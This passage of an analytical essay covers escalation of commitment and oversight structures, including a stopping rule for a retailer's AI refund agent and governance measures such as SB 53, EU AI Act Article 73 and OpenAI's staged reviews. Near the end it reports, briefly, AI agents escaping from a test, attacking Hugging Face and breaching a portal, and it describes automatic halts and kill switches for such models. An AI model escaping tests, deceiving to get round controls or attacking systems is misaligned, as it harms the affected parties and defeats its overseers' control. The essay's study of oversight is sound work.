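*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested both pieces of advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Participants imagined running a division that had budgeted $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop and lose $60,000 for certain, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Continuing meant an average loss of $80,000.

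Half of the participants read that they had authorised the spending, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Some then read that the person who authorised it had shown good judgement, while others read that the judgement had been poor and that people could see the result as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| Who authorised the spending | Told that the judgement was good | Told that the judgement was poor |
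|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Reassurance backfired, since managers who had authorised the spending were about twice as likely to continue if they had just read that their judgement was good. Overall, 50% of responsible managers and 45% of newcomers continued, so responsibility made little difference.

Dunegan and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the original decision-maker and describe disappointing results in negative terms, but another of their measures supports using a newcomer. They asked participants for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. The right answer is 40%, because a 40% chance of recovering $100,000 is worth $40,000. Managers responsible for the original decision required 29% on average after reassurance, which was too bold, and 49% after criticism,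 which was too cautious. Newcomers required 41% after reassurance and 40% after criticism.

Newcomers' answers varied widely, with many far from 40%, but their average barely changed with the description of the earlier decision. That is useful in a company where the people describing the decision may have an interest in the answer.

Criticism might also discourage reporting. If the retailer called each stolen account a disaster and blamed the sponsor, the sponsor's staff might report fewer of them. This experiment couldn't measure that effect because every participant received accurate facts. The reassuring message in the experiment suggested that the plan had been a good one, which is a reason to continue it. The retailer could instead promise that the sponsor's job is safe whatever happens to the agent and say nothing about whether buying it was wise.

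### Choosing a successor

A newcomer may be less attached to a goal they had no part in setting or pursuing. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) tested this with students who had a minute to find as many examples of the letter "a" in a passage as they could. Some set their own target, others worked towards one the researchers assigned, and a third group took over from someone who had missed theirs. The targets were the same in each group.

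Participants then divided another two minutes between the missed target and a new task. In 31 matched sets of three, those who had set their own target spent 71% of that time on it, compared with 60% for those who had been assigned a target and 51% for those who had inherited one. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically clear.

An average of 51% may not reflect careful judgement. The newcomers' answers also varied only about half as much as those of the other groups, so many of them may have split the time roughly equally because they had no better idea. A two-minute puzzle is very different from running an AI agent. But if the pattern holds, the retailer shouldn't replace the sponsor with a deputy who has spent a year working on the refund agent, since the deputy may be nearly as attached to it.

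*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) revisited Staw's 1976 experiment to test the remedy. The first of its two experiments found no evidence that the effect was stable over time, so replacing the sponsor may be less dependable than the older advice implies.

A successor's own opinions may explain part of this. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who merely preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. Experiments assign successors at random, but a company's chief executive picks the successor and may well choose someone who believes in AI agents. That person has no earlier decision to justify, but may still keep the refund agent for the same reasons as the original sponsor.

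A successor's sympathy for the sponsor could have the same effect. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a version of Staw's task in which someone else had chosen the failing division. Students who had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings gave the division more money than students who had tried to stay objective (a difference of 0.58 standard deviations, p = 0.04). In another experiment, 54 students set the pay rise and extra holiday of a poorly performing employee whom someone else had hired. They were more generous if they had written about a day in the hiring manager's life from that manager's point of view.

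The last experiment involved 33 economics students, who presumably knew that past spending shouldn't affect a decision. Those who had first written about working with other people gave more money to a predecessor's failing division than those who had written about working alone. All three experiments were small, and two of the results only just reached statistical significance, so the real effects are probably weaker than reported. The results are still a reason to doubt that a close colleague of the sponsor would be much stricter than the sponsor.

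The retailer could ask candidates whether they would have bought the agent before showing them any results. Appointing the agent's fiercest critic would replace one bias with another. The head of fraud may be a better choice, provided they didn't campaign for or against the purchase, because their job is to reduce theft whether a person or a program allows it.

### Bank executives and bad loans

Banks offer a way to study handovers outside the laboratory because they have to estimate their own losses. A bank records an expected loss, called a provision, when it doubts that a borrower will repay, and writes the loan off when it gives up on recovering the money. An executive who approved the loan can delay both steps by remaining optimistic.

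*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted higher provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which makes it less likely that banks were just dismissing executives for making bad loans. But a board that had lost patience with management might have replaced the executives and then demanded more honest accounts, in which case the new executives would be only partly responsible for the increase.

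*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) largely avoids that problem. Chief executives of India's government-owned banks retire at an age set by the government, so the timing of a change does not depend on the bank's performance. Across 79 such changes, new chief executives raised provisions relative to income by 8.5% in their first quarter. The extra provisions mostly reflected loans that later went bad, so the new chief executives were not just making the accounts look worse to show an improvement afterwards.

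The new chief executives also cut lending by about 7% in the year they took over. When they announced their results, share prices fell 1.7% relative to what investors would normally expect. Investors should have welcomed the results if the new chief executives had only been telling the truth about old loans. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that they were protecting themselves from blame for risks they had inherited and did not yet understand.

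Another stolen account would count against a new owner of the refund agent, while the savings from keeping a sound agent would go to the product department. The Indian results suggest that such a person would acknowledge faults sooner but might also withdraw an agent worth keeping. The retailer could reduce this risk by holding the new owner responsible for the cost of unnecessary suspensions as well as for thefts.

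### When a bad rating triggers a handover

A company can't replace the sponsor every time someone complains, so it needs a trigger, and the obvious one is a severity rating. The retailer could decide, for example, that control of the refund agent passes from the product executive to the head of fraud after any severity-1 incident.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found a serious weakness in this kind of rule in a study of a bank's lending decisions. The bank tried to prevent escalation by monitoring decision-makers more closely and by replacing them, and both measures reduced commitment to failing borrowers. But some decision-makers resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating when doing so would trigger the bank's intervention, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. The researchers call this intervention avoidance.

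The decision-makers could delay a downgrade without lying, because a borrower's prospects are usually uncertain. An officer who would lose control of the account after a downgrade has a reason to wait for one more quarter's figures. Similarly, an engineer on the refund agent's product team may honestly be unsure whether one stolen account is severity 1 or severity 2, but has a reason to choose severity 2 if severity 1 means that the engineer's manager loses control of the agent.

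A handover rule can still be worthwhile even if it leads staff to avoid some ratings. Suppose the agent develops 100 serious faults over several years. Without the rule, staff rate 80 of them correctly and the sponsor restricts the agent after half of those, or 40. With the rule, the head of fraud restricts it after 90% of the faults that staff rate correctly. If staff rated as honestly as before, the company would act on 72 faults. If they rated only 50 correctly, it would act on 45, just five more than without the rule. If they rated fewer than about 44 correctly, the company would act on more faults by leaving the sponsor in charge.

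The company's records would also become less accurate, because recorded severity-1 incidents would fall from 80 to 50 even though the agent was no safer.

One answer is to let people outside the project check the ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems* describes groups within banks that confirm that staff change risk ratings when they should. If a bank's officers identify loans for review, the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Exam Manual* (2020) has examiners ask whether the bank has set out the consequences of withholding one.

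Another answer is to schedule the handover in advance. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy recommended moving each corporate borrower to a different loan officer after three years. During the first two years, officers' ratings grew less informative and more optimistic than those of other banks lending to the same firms. By the end of the second year, firms with the best rating were as likely to default as firms with the next best, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was near, the two groups' default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

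The officers had good reason to become more honest. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later had 15% fewer firms to manage, but the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large if the successor exposed the bad news instead. Officers could expect this to happen, because successors lost nothing by reporting bad news in their first six months. Computer-generated ratings based on firms' accounts showed no such change in the third year, which suggests that the officers had changed their behaviour rather than that the firms had suddenly become riskier.

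An officer at this bank couldn't prevent the handover by giving a firm a good rating, whereas the decision-makers McNamara and colleagues studied had something to gain by doing so. Ratings also became more accurate even when the expected handover never took place. The retailer might therefore get much of the benefit by announcing that it will draw lots at the end of each year to decide whether another executive takes over the refund agent. This would work only if the successor could find old faults, so the retailer would have to keep full records of the agent's actions and let the successor read them.

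### A stopping rule for the refund agent

A stopping rule can avoid the rating problem if it depends on something that the sponsor's staff don't grade. Suppose the refund agent changes 5,000 email addresses a week. The retailer could adopt this rule before launch:

> Each week, staff who report to the head of fraud contact randomly chosen customers whose email addresses the agent changed, using the contact details held before the change, until 500 have said whether they requested it. If more than two say they did not, or if fewer than 500 have answered by Friday, the agent loses its permission to change email addresses at 5 p.m. that day. Human staff then make the changes until the agent passes its original test with impostors again and the head of fraud restores its permission.

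The measured quantity is the number of unauthorised changes in the sample, and the limit is two. The owner is the head of fraud, who doesn't report to the product executive. The default action is to remove one permission unless somebody stops it.

The sample should be big enough to tell a sound agent from a faulty one. Suppose a sound agent gives away one account in every 1,000 changes and a faulty one gives away one in 100. In any week, the faulty agent has an 88% chance of exceeding the limit and the sound agent has a 1.4% chance, so the retailer would suspend a sound agent by mistake about once every 70 weeks. That is tolerable if a suspension means a few days of extra work for human staff, but not if the rule shuts down the whole agent. The retailer could use the break-even calculation for rollback to decide what rate of theft it can accept, and choose the limit to match.

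A sponsor who wanted to keep the permission could weaken every part of this rule, often with a reasonable argument. The definition of "unauthorised" is the easiest part to weaken, because the sponsor could classify cases where customers let a thief see their order number as customer error. The sponsor could also have staff check changes by writing to the new email address, where a thief would confirm them. The sponsor may fairly object that the sample could exaggerate the problem unless staff also telephone people, since victims of theft will answer messages sent to their old address but customers who have abandoned theirs won't.

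The head of fraud could detect reclassification by adding ten staged thefts to the sample each month, without telling the people who classify the answers, and excluding the staged thefts from the weekly count. If only six are classified as unauthorised, the weekly count is too low. The retailer should also keep the original answers so that anyone can recalculate the total.

The limit and the sample size are just numbers, so changing them looks like a technical adjustment. The table shows how much each change would matter for the faulty agent, which gives away about 50 accounts a week.

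| Version of the rule | Chance of suspension each week | Average number of accounts given away before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 88% | 57 |
| Half the thefts reclassified as customer error | 46% | 110 |
| Limit raised from two to five | 38% | 130 |
| Sample cut from 500 to 100, limit still two | 8% | 630 |

Cutting the sample does the most damage, but it may attract the least attention because the limit stays at two and the sponsor can present the change as a saving. All three changes also make the retailer less likely to suspend a sound agent, so a sponsor could propose any of them in good faith. The retailer should log who asked for each change, when, and what the latest count was. It could also delay every change to the rule by three months, so that a sponsor couldn't use one to escape this week's result.

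The owner is harder to protect. The sponsor might persuade the chief executive to move the fraud team into the product department or to cut its budget. Cutting the budget would work against the sponsor, since under this rule too few answers also lead to suspension. Moving the team would be visible in the organisation chart and in who sets the head of fraud's pay. But if the chief executive is the sponsor, everyone inside the company ultimately works for the sponsor, so the owner would have to report to the board.

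Asking for an exception is the most tempting way to weaken the default action, because engineers may have a repair ready for Monday and suspending the agent over a weekend can seem pointless. About 50 customers lose their accounts with each week's exception for the faulty agent, so three in a row lead to more lost accounts than raising the limit to five. One exception may be sensible, but a fourth for the same repair would suggest that the rule no longer applies. The retailer could require the person granting an exception to sign it and give a reason, as the head of the agency behind HealthCare.gov did when authorising an unfinished site. It could also make each exception expire after seven days and report the total number of exceptions to the board.

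A sponsor could also leave the rule intact but move the work to another program. If that program changed the email addresses instead, the refund agent's count would fall to zero while the thefts continued. The rule should therefore cover any software that changes an email address without human approval. The retailer should track changes as well as thefts, because a sudden drop in changes from 5,000 a week to 500 would show that the work had moved.

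## Independent review, protected reporting and outside oversight

The retailer's stopping rule works only while the sponsor has no control over the head of fraud. A chief executive could cut the fraud team's budget, appoint a friendlier head or stop giving the team the agent's records. Other industries have spent decades trying to protect people in that position, and lawmakers and AI companies have recently begun to copy them. Most of the evidence comes from failures, so it shows how leaders get around safeguards but can't be used to estimate how often safeguards work.

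### An independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun to see it as a maintenance problem.

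The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed the accident on NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The managers responsible for launching the shuttle on time also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported at the time.

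The board wanted NASA to give those powers to an independent engineering authority. According to the recommendations published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, run the hazard reporting systems, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

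An authority like this mainly addresses weak tests and convenient labels. At the retailer, it would decide what counts as an unauthorised change of email address and whether the refund agent can have another week's exception. It would do less for a support worker who is afraid to report a theft, although it would give that worker somewhere to report it outside the sponsor's department.

After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission described a "silent safety" system at NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recalled that budget cuts had left that system short of staff, independence and authority. Seventeen years after Challenger, the board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but did not. NASA's follow-up review, in a chapter called *Organizational Structure*, treated the lack of authority and independence as a problem for the whole agency,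 not only for the shuttle.

NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it described in its 2004 plan as providing independent testing and analysis across the agency, and set up an Independent Technical Authority. An outside task group concluded in its report, posted on SpaceRef, that NASA had met the intent of the management recommendations, though seven members added a separate statement criticising the agency's leadership. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had asked for annual reports to Congress so that NASA could not quietly drop the reforms once flights resumed.

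The new arrangement faced a hard test before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still come off the tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had not appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

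Unlike in 2003, the objections reached the person making the decision, who had to reject them openly and under his own name. However, the reviewers could not overrule him. The open rejection is the better part of this arrangement, and a retailer could copy it by requiring a chief executive who overrules the head of fraud to do so in writing and send a copy to the board.

The shuttle's later record can't settle whether the reforms worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been

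(1 − 2/113)²² = 0.68.

NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a real improvement might have come from these changes rather than the new authority.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether other people's controls work. In a large company, the chief auditor usually reports to a committee of the board, which approves the audit plan and has a say in the chief auditor's appointment. This can help when an executive sponsor disregards bad news, because the auditor can take it to the board without going through the sponsor.

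Auditors at the retailer could do their work without testing the refund agent themselves. They could check that the fraud team contacts 500 customers a week, compare a sample of stolen accounts with the severity ratings in the incident reports, and count the exceptions. If the sponsor had moved email changes to another program, auditors would find out by comparing the two programs' records.

The easiest way for a leader to keep auditors from examining a project is to leave it out of the audit plan. Phoenix shows that even planned audits may never happen. A leader can also limit the auditors' access to records or leave the audit team without anyone who understands AI. Even without such interference, a company may audit too rarely. If auditors examine the agent every three years and the retailer installs a new model every three months, they will see one version in twelve.

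There is little direct evidence that auditors make leaders act on bad news about a favoured project. Managers ignored the auditors Keil and Robey interviewed, and in an experiment with accounting students, an auditor's good relationship with the project mattered more than the board's support. But an auditor who values that relationship too much may soften the findings.

### Effective challenge at banks

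Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much risk they can take. In 2011 US regulators advised them to subject their models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced that advice in April 2026, keeps the term. The term means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

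Few people at the retailer meet all three conditions. A test engineer in the product department has expertise but works for the sponsor. An outside consultant is more independent but may have no power to delay a launch. A board member has that power but may not be able to judge whether 500 requests from impostors make a good test.

Deadlines can defeat effective challenge, which is meant to prevent weak tests. In January 2012 an office at JPMorgan Chase was exceeding one of its risk limits and wanted to switch to a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. Managers pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly. The bank's inquiry later found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. The office lost about $6 billion that year on bad trades that the new model had made look less risky. The 2011 guidance had been in force for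 less than a year, so the case shows how effective challenge can fail but is not a fair test of it.

The 2026 revision weakened the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 version. It told banks that they would not be criticised for failing to follow the new one, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance was never law, but the revision makes clear that it is optional. The OCC expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

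The new text puts less weight on reviewers' place in the organisation. Under it, the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on the structure of the risk department. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the revision as less prescriptive in general. Putting less weight on structure has some merit, since a separate department can still do a poor review, but a sponsor could now argue that colleagues in the same department are rigorous enough. The guidance also accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before the review is complete, as long as the bank considers limits or closer monitoring, but a leader who has promised investors a launch date will usually think the need is urgent.

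More importantly, the guidance excludes AI agents. The Federal Reserve calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk practices. The regulators promised to ask the industry how it uses AI.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI. The framework has 16 components, including testing, human oversight and independent challenge. The OCC suggests matching controls to the harm an agent could do rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a bank's equivalent of the refund agent would need close supervision.

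The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own playbook in September, listing questions and documents that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). An examiner who asks for a test report can still help, because the testers then know that someone outside the sponsor's control may read it.

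### Personal liability and the TSB fine

British financial regulators can fine executives personally. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks must record what each senior manager is responsible for, and each manager must take reasonable steps to run that area properly. In principle, this prevents executives from disregarding warnings, because they have a reason to read them before making a decision they may have to explain to a regulator.

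The best-documented case involving a technology project comes from TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved from computer systems rented from Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. The customer data transferred intact, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

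The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled (*Final Notice*, 2023). Abarca was a sponsor of the migration in almost every sense. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, had begun designing the migration while still at Sabadell, and co-wrote a paper at TSB recommending the new platform. He later had to judge whether his former company was ready to run it.

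The warning signs resemble those at Phoenix and HealthCare.gov. TSB had planned to migrate in November 2017 but fell behind. It announced that it would migrate in early 2018 instead, almost a month before its board approved the new plan. That plan had 15 principles for limiting risk, and in January 2018 the bank's risk team warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of them. But Abarca had played a key part in postponing the first date, and the regulator accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until everything was ready. The case is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust than of a leader determined to launch regardless of the risks.

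The regulator faulted Abarca partly for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the few services that had moved early, such as the mobile app and cash machines. It also criticised how he handled a letter of 5 April 2018, in which SABIS said it was confident the platform was ready, relying partly on assurances from its own suppliers. Some of these assurances were expectations rather than facts, and some tests were unfinished. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers. He told the board it could rely on the confirmation, but the board's papers did not include the letter, even though the memo recommending the migration ran to 972 pages.

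TSB had independent reviewers through its "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in which business units manage their own risks, a risk department challenges them and internal auditors check both. Consultants wrote more than 40 further reports. But in the memo, the risk department and the auditors were asked for opinions on the business units' interpretation of the facts. Adding reviewers helps much less when they rely on the same evidence. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all of them miss it is 12.5%, but if all three rely on the same mistaken letter, it could be as high as 50%.

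Objections raised after the migration would also have been useless because it was then essentially impossible to return to the Lloyds platform, and liability does not make a system easier to withdraw.

Whether the fine changed other executives' behaviour is unknown. It came five years after the failure and was small for a senior banker. Suppose a rushed launch has a 20% chance of failing badly and the regulator fines one executive in four after such failures. The expected fine is

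0.20 × 0.25 × £81,620 = about £4,100,

which a modest bonus for launching on time would outweigh. The threat to a career may matter more. Macfarlanes, a law firm, notes that another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had 47 investigations open into senior managers in April 2022, and even an investigation without a fine can be damaging. But fear for a career also gives executives a reason to hide bad news.

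Liability probably does the most good when it punishes careless assurances rather than failed projects. The Bank of England, which includes the regulator, stressed that Abarca should have considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board. An executive can still weaken that duty by collecting reassuring letters or by sharing responsibility so widely that nobody has to check anything. TSB's executives signed identical attestations, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. The regime also covers only financial firms, so it would not apply to the retailer's sponsor.

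### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and give certain staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. They must also send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern and report the concerns to officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

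SB 53's anonymous reporting channel addresses both employees' silence about concerns and executives' failure to act on them. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring did speak up, but the executives did not act. Under SB 53, a concern raised through the channel should reach the company's directors within about three months, whatever the executives think of it. The directors may still do nothing, but they can't later claim they weren't told.

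However, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. These employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports an agent that often deletes customers' files would have to rely on other employment laws for protection.

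The incident-reporting duty is narrow as well. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal nor its agents' attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies, and the company's own lawyers could argue over whether either does.

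Leaders can also limit who has anything to report. Spreading safety staff across product teams makes it less clear who is "responsible" for assessing catastrophic risk, and a team that never receives the test results can't raise concerns about them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

It is too early to know whether the law works. The state is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports in 2027. Even then, a small number of reports could mean that the models are safe, that staff are afraid to report problems, or that few events meet the definitions.

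### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports about less extreme harm. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

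Article 73 requires companies to report incidents to the authorities, but it depends on reporting inside the company. An incident counts only if the AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly. If an engineer records "user error" as the cause, as Amazon did in public after its December outage, the company's lawyers may never learn that there was something to report. The word "indirectly" makes user error a weaker excuse for not reporting, but someone still has to connect the AI system to the harm.

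Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before those dates, and there is no record yet to judge it by. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

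### What the laws mean for ordinary companies

SB 53 does not cover a retailer that rents a model from a developer, no matter how much harm its agent does. The EU act also covers companies that use a high-risk system, and Article 73 requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities. A company using such a system must tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident, and one that builds the system for itself may count as the provider. The act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not handling refunds. Most of the coding and customer-service agents behind the disputes of 2025 and 2026 would fall outside Article 73, unless a company used them for something on the list.

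Older laws cover some of the gap. When the refund agent gives a thief access to an account, it also exposes personal data. In Britain and the EU, the retailer would normally have to tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. British law also protects workers who report that their employer has broken a legal obligation. The support worker who noticed the theft may therefore have better legal protection than they realise, but only because the agent exposed personal data. If it had wrongly refused 10,000 genuine refunds instead, these reporting rules might not apply.

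### OpenAI's rules for its own models

After its agents' attacks in 2026, OpenAI wrote stricter rules for itself. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. In November, OpenAI published rules for three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage.

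The review between research and staff use matters because much of the harm in 2026 happened before release. A launch review would have come too late to stop agents escaping from a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU act, covers publicly released models but only some risks from models used internally. The November rules therefore go further than the processes OpenAI wrote for those laws.

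OpenAI also wants its reviewers to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the refund agent would have to include the reasons impostors can't take over accounts, test results that support those reasons and responses to the strongest objections. This makes weak testing easier to spot. If nobody had tested well-informed impostors, for example, that part of the argument would have no evidence to support it.

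In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI companies would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on its framework, but thought that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning.

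Even experienced industries write bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the independent adviser wrongly approved their work. A team that believes in its AI agent could make the same mistake, collecting evidence for a conclusion it has already reached.

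Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of internal experts advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the executives who may propose changes to the newer governance framework include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. All of them ultimately work for the chief executive of the company whose launches they may have to delay.

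One way to review launches independently of the chief executive is to give a board committee the power to delay them. OpenAI did this in 2024, as Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The committee kept that power when OpenAI restructured, under a 2025 agreement with two state attorneys general, and it is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. This is a stronger arrangement than most companies have, but committee members work part-time and depend on staff to tell them what a model has done. Delaying a launch against the executives' wishes would be better evidence of the committee's independence than its formal powers are.

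On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which addresses late rollback. Its *Safety* page describes the system as a way to track and stop AI workloads. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, under the rules published nine days later, monitoring also stops a training job automatically if the model reaches the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

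The automatic stop is a better safeguard against an overcommitted leader than the 35-second limit, because nobody has to decide to use it. But a similar mechanism failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test this one often. The 35-second limit helps only after someone gives the order. The two employees' warnings about monitoring went unheeded for months, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. The switch's speed matters less than whether the engineer on duty can press it without asking anyone and without getting in trouble for a false alarm.

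### The Paris Call

Another weakness of company rules is that the company can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A commitment shared among companies could make this harder and reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported the main criticism, that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

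The critics are right that this gives a committed leader wide discretion. Any company can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for the model it most wants to launch, and if alerts have no deadline, it can hold them until after the launch. Sharing alerts promptly could still be useful, since learning about one company's escaped agent may help others find the same fault. But a company whose staff are afraid to report incidents will have few alerts to share.

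### Comparing the structures

The table's ratings reflect the strength of evidence that each structure changes what leaders do about bad news, not how sensible it sounds. None is rated "strong" because nobody has compared similar projects with and without such a structure.

| Structure | Main failure addressed | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent technical authority | Weak tests | Limited: NASA's reviewers objected openly in 2006, but its head overruled them | Depends on leaders for money and the final decision |
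| Internal audit | Disregard | Weak | Leaders can keep a project out of the audit plan |
| Effective challenge | Weak tests | Weak, with a well-documented failure at JPMorgan Chase | Optional, and the main US guidance excludes AI agents |
| Personal liability | Disregard | Weak: the TSB fine punished a careless assurance but came five years later | Small fines, and only for financial firms |
| SB 53 | Silence and disregard | None yet | Covers few employees and only the gravest risks |
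| Article 73 | Silence towards authorities | None yet | Covers only high-risk systems, whose rules the EU has postponed |
| Safety cases and staged review | Weak tests | Mixed in other industries, little for AI | Authors may assume that the system is safe |
| Central halt system | Late rollback | Limited: OpenAI can stop models quickly, but an earlier automatic stop failed | A manual halt still needs someone willing to order it |
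| Paris Call | Silence between companies | None yet | No deadlines or common limits |

The structures also depend on one another. An anonymous channel can bring the board a warning about the refund agent, but the directors then need someone outside the product department to test whether it is true. If the test confirms the fault, the retailer still needs staff who can take over the agent's work. For a company of that size, the cheapest useful step may be for the board's audit committee to set the head of fraud's budget and pay, and for the fraud team to get direct access to the agent's records. The sponsor could still argue that the agent should keep its permissions, but could no longer decide how much the people checking it can see.
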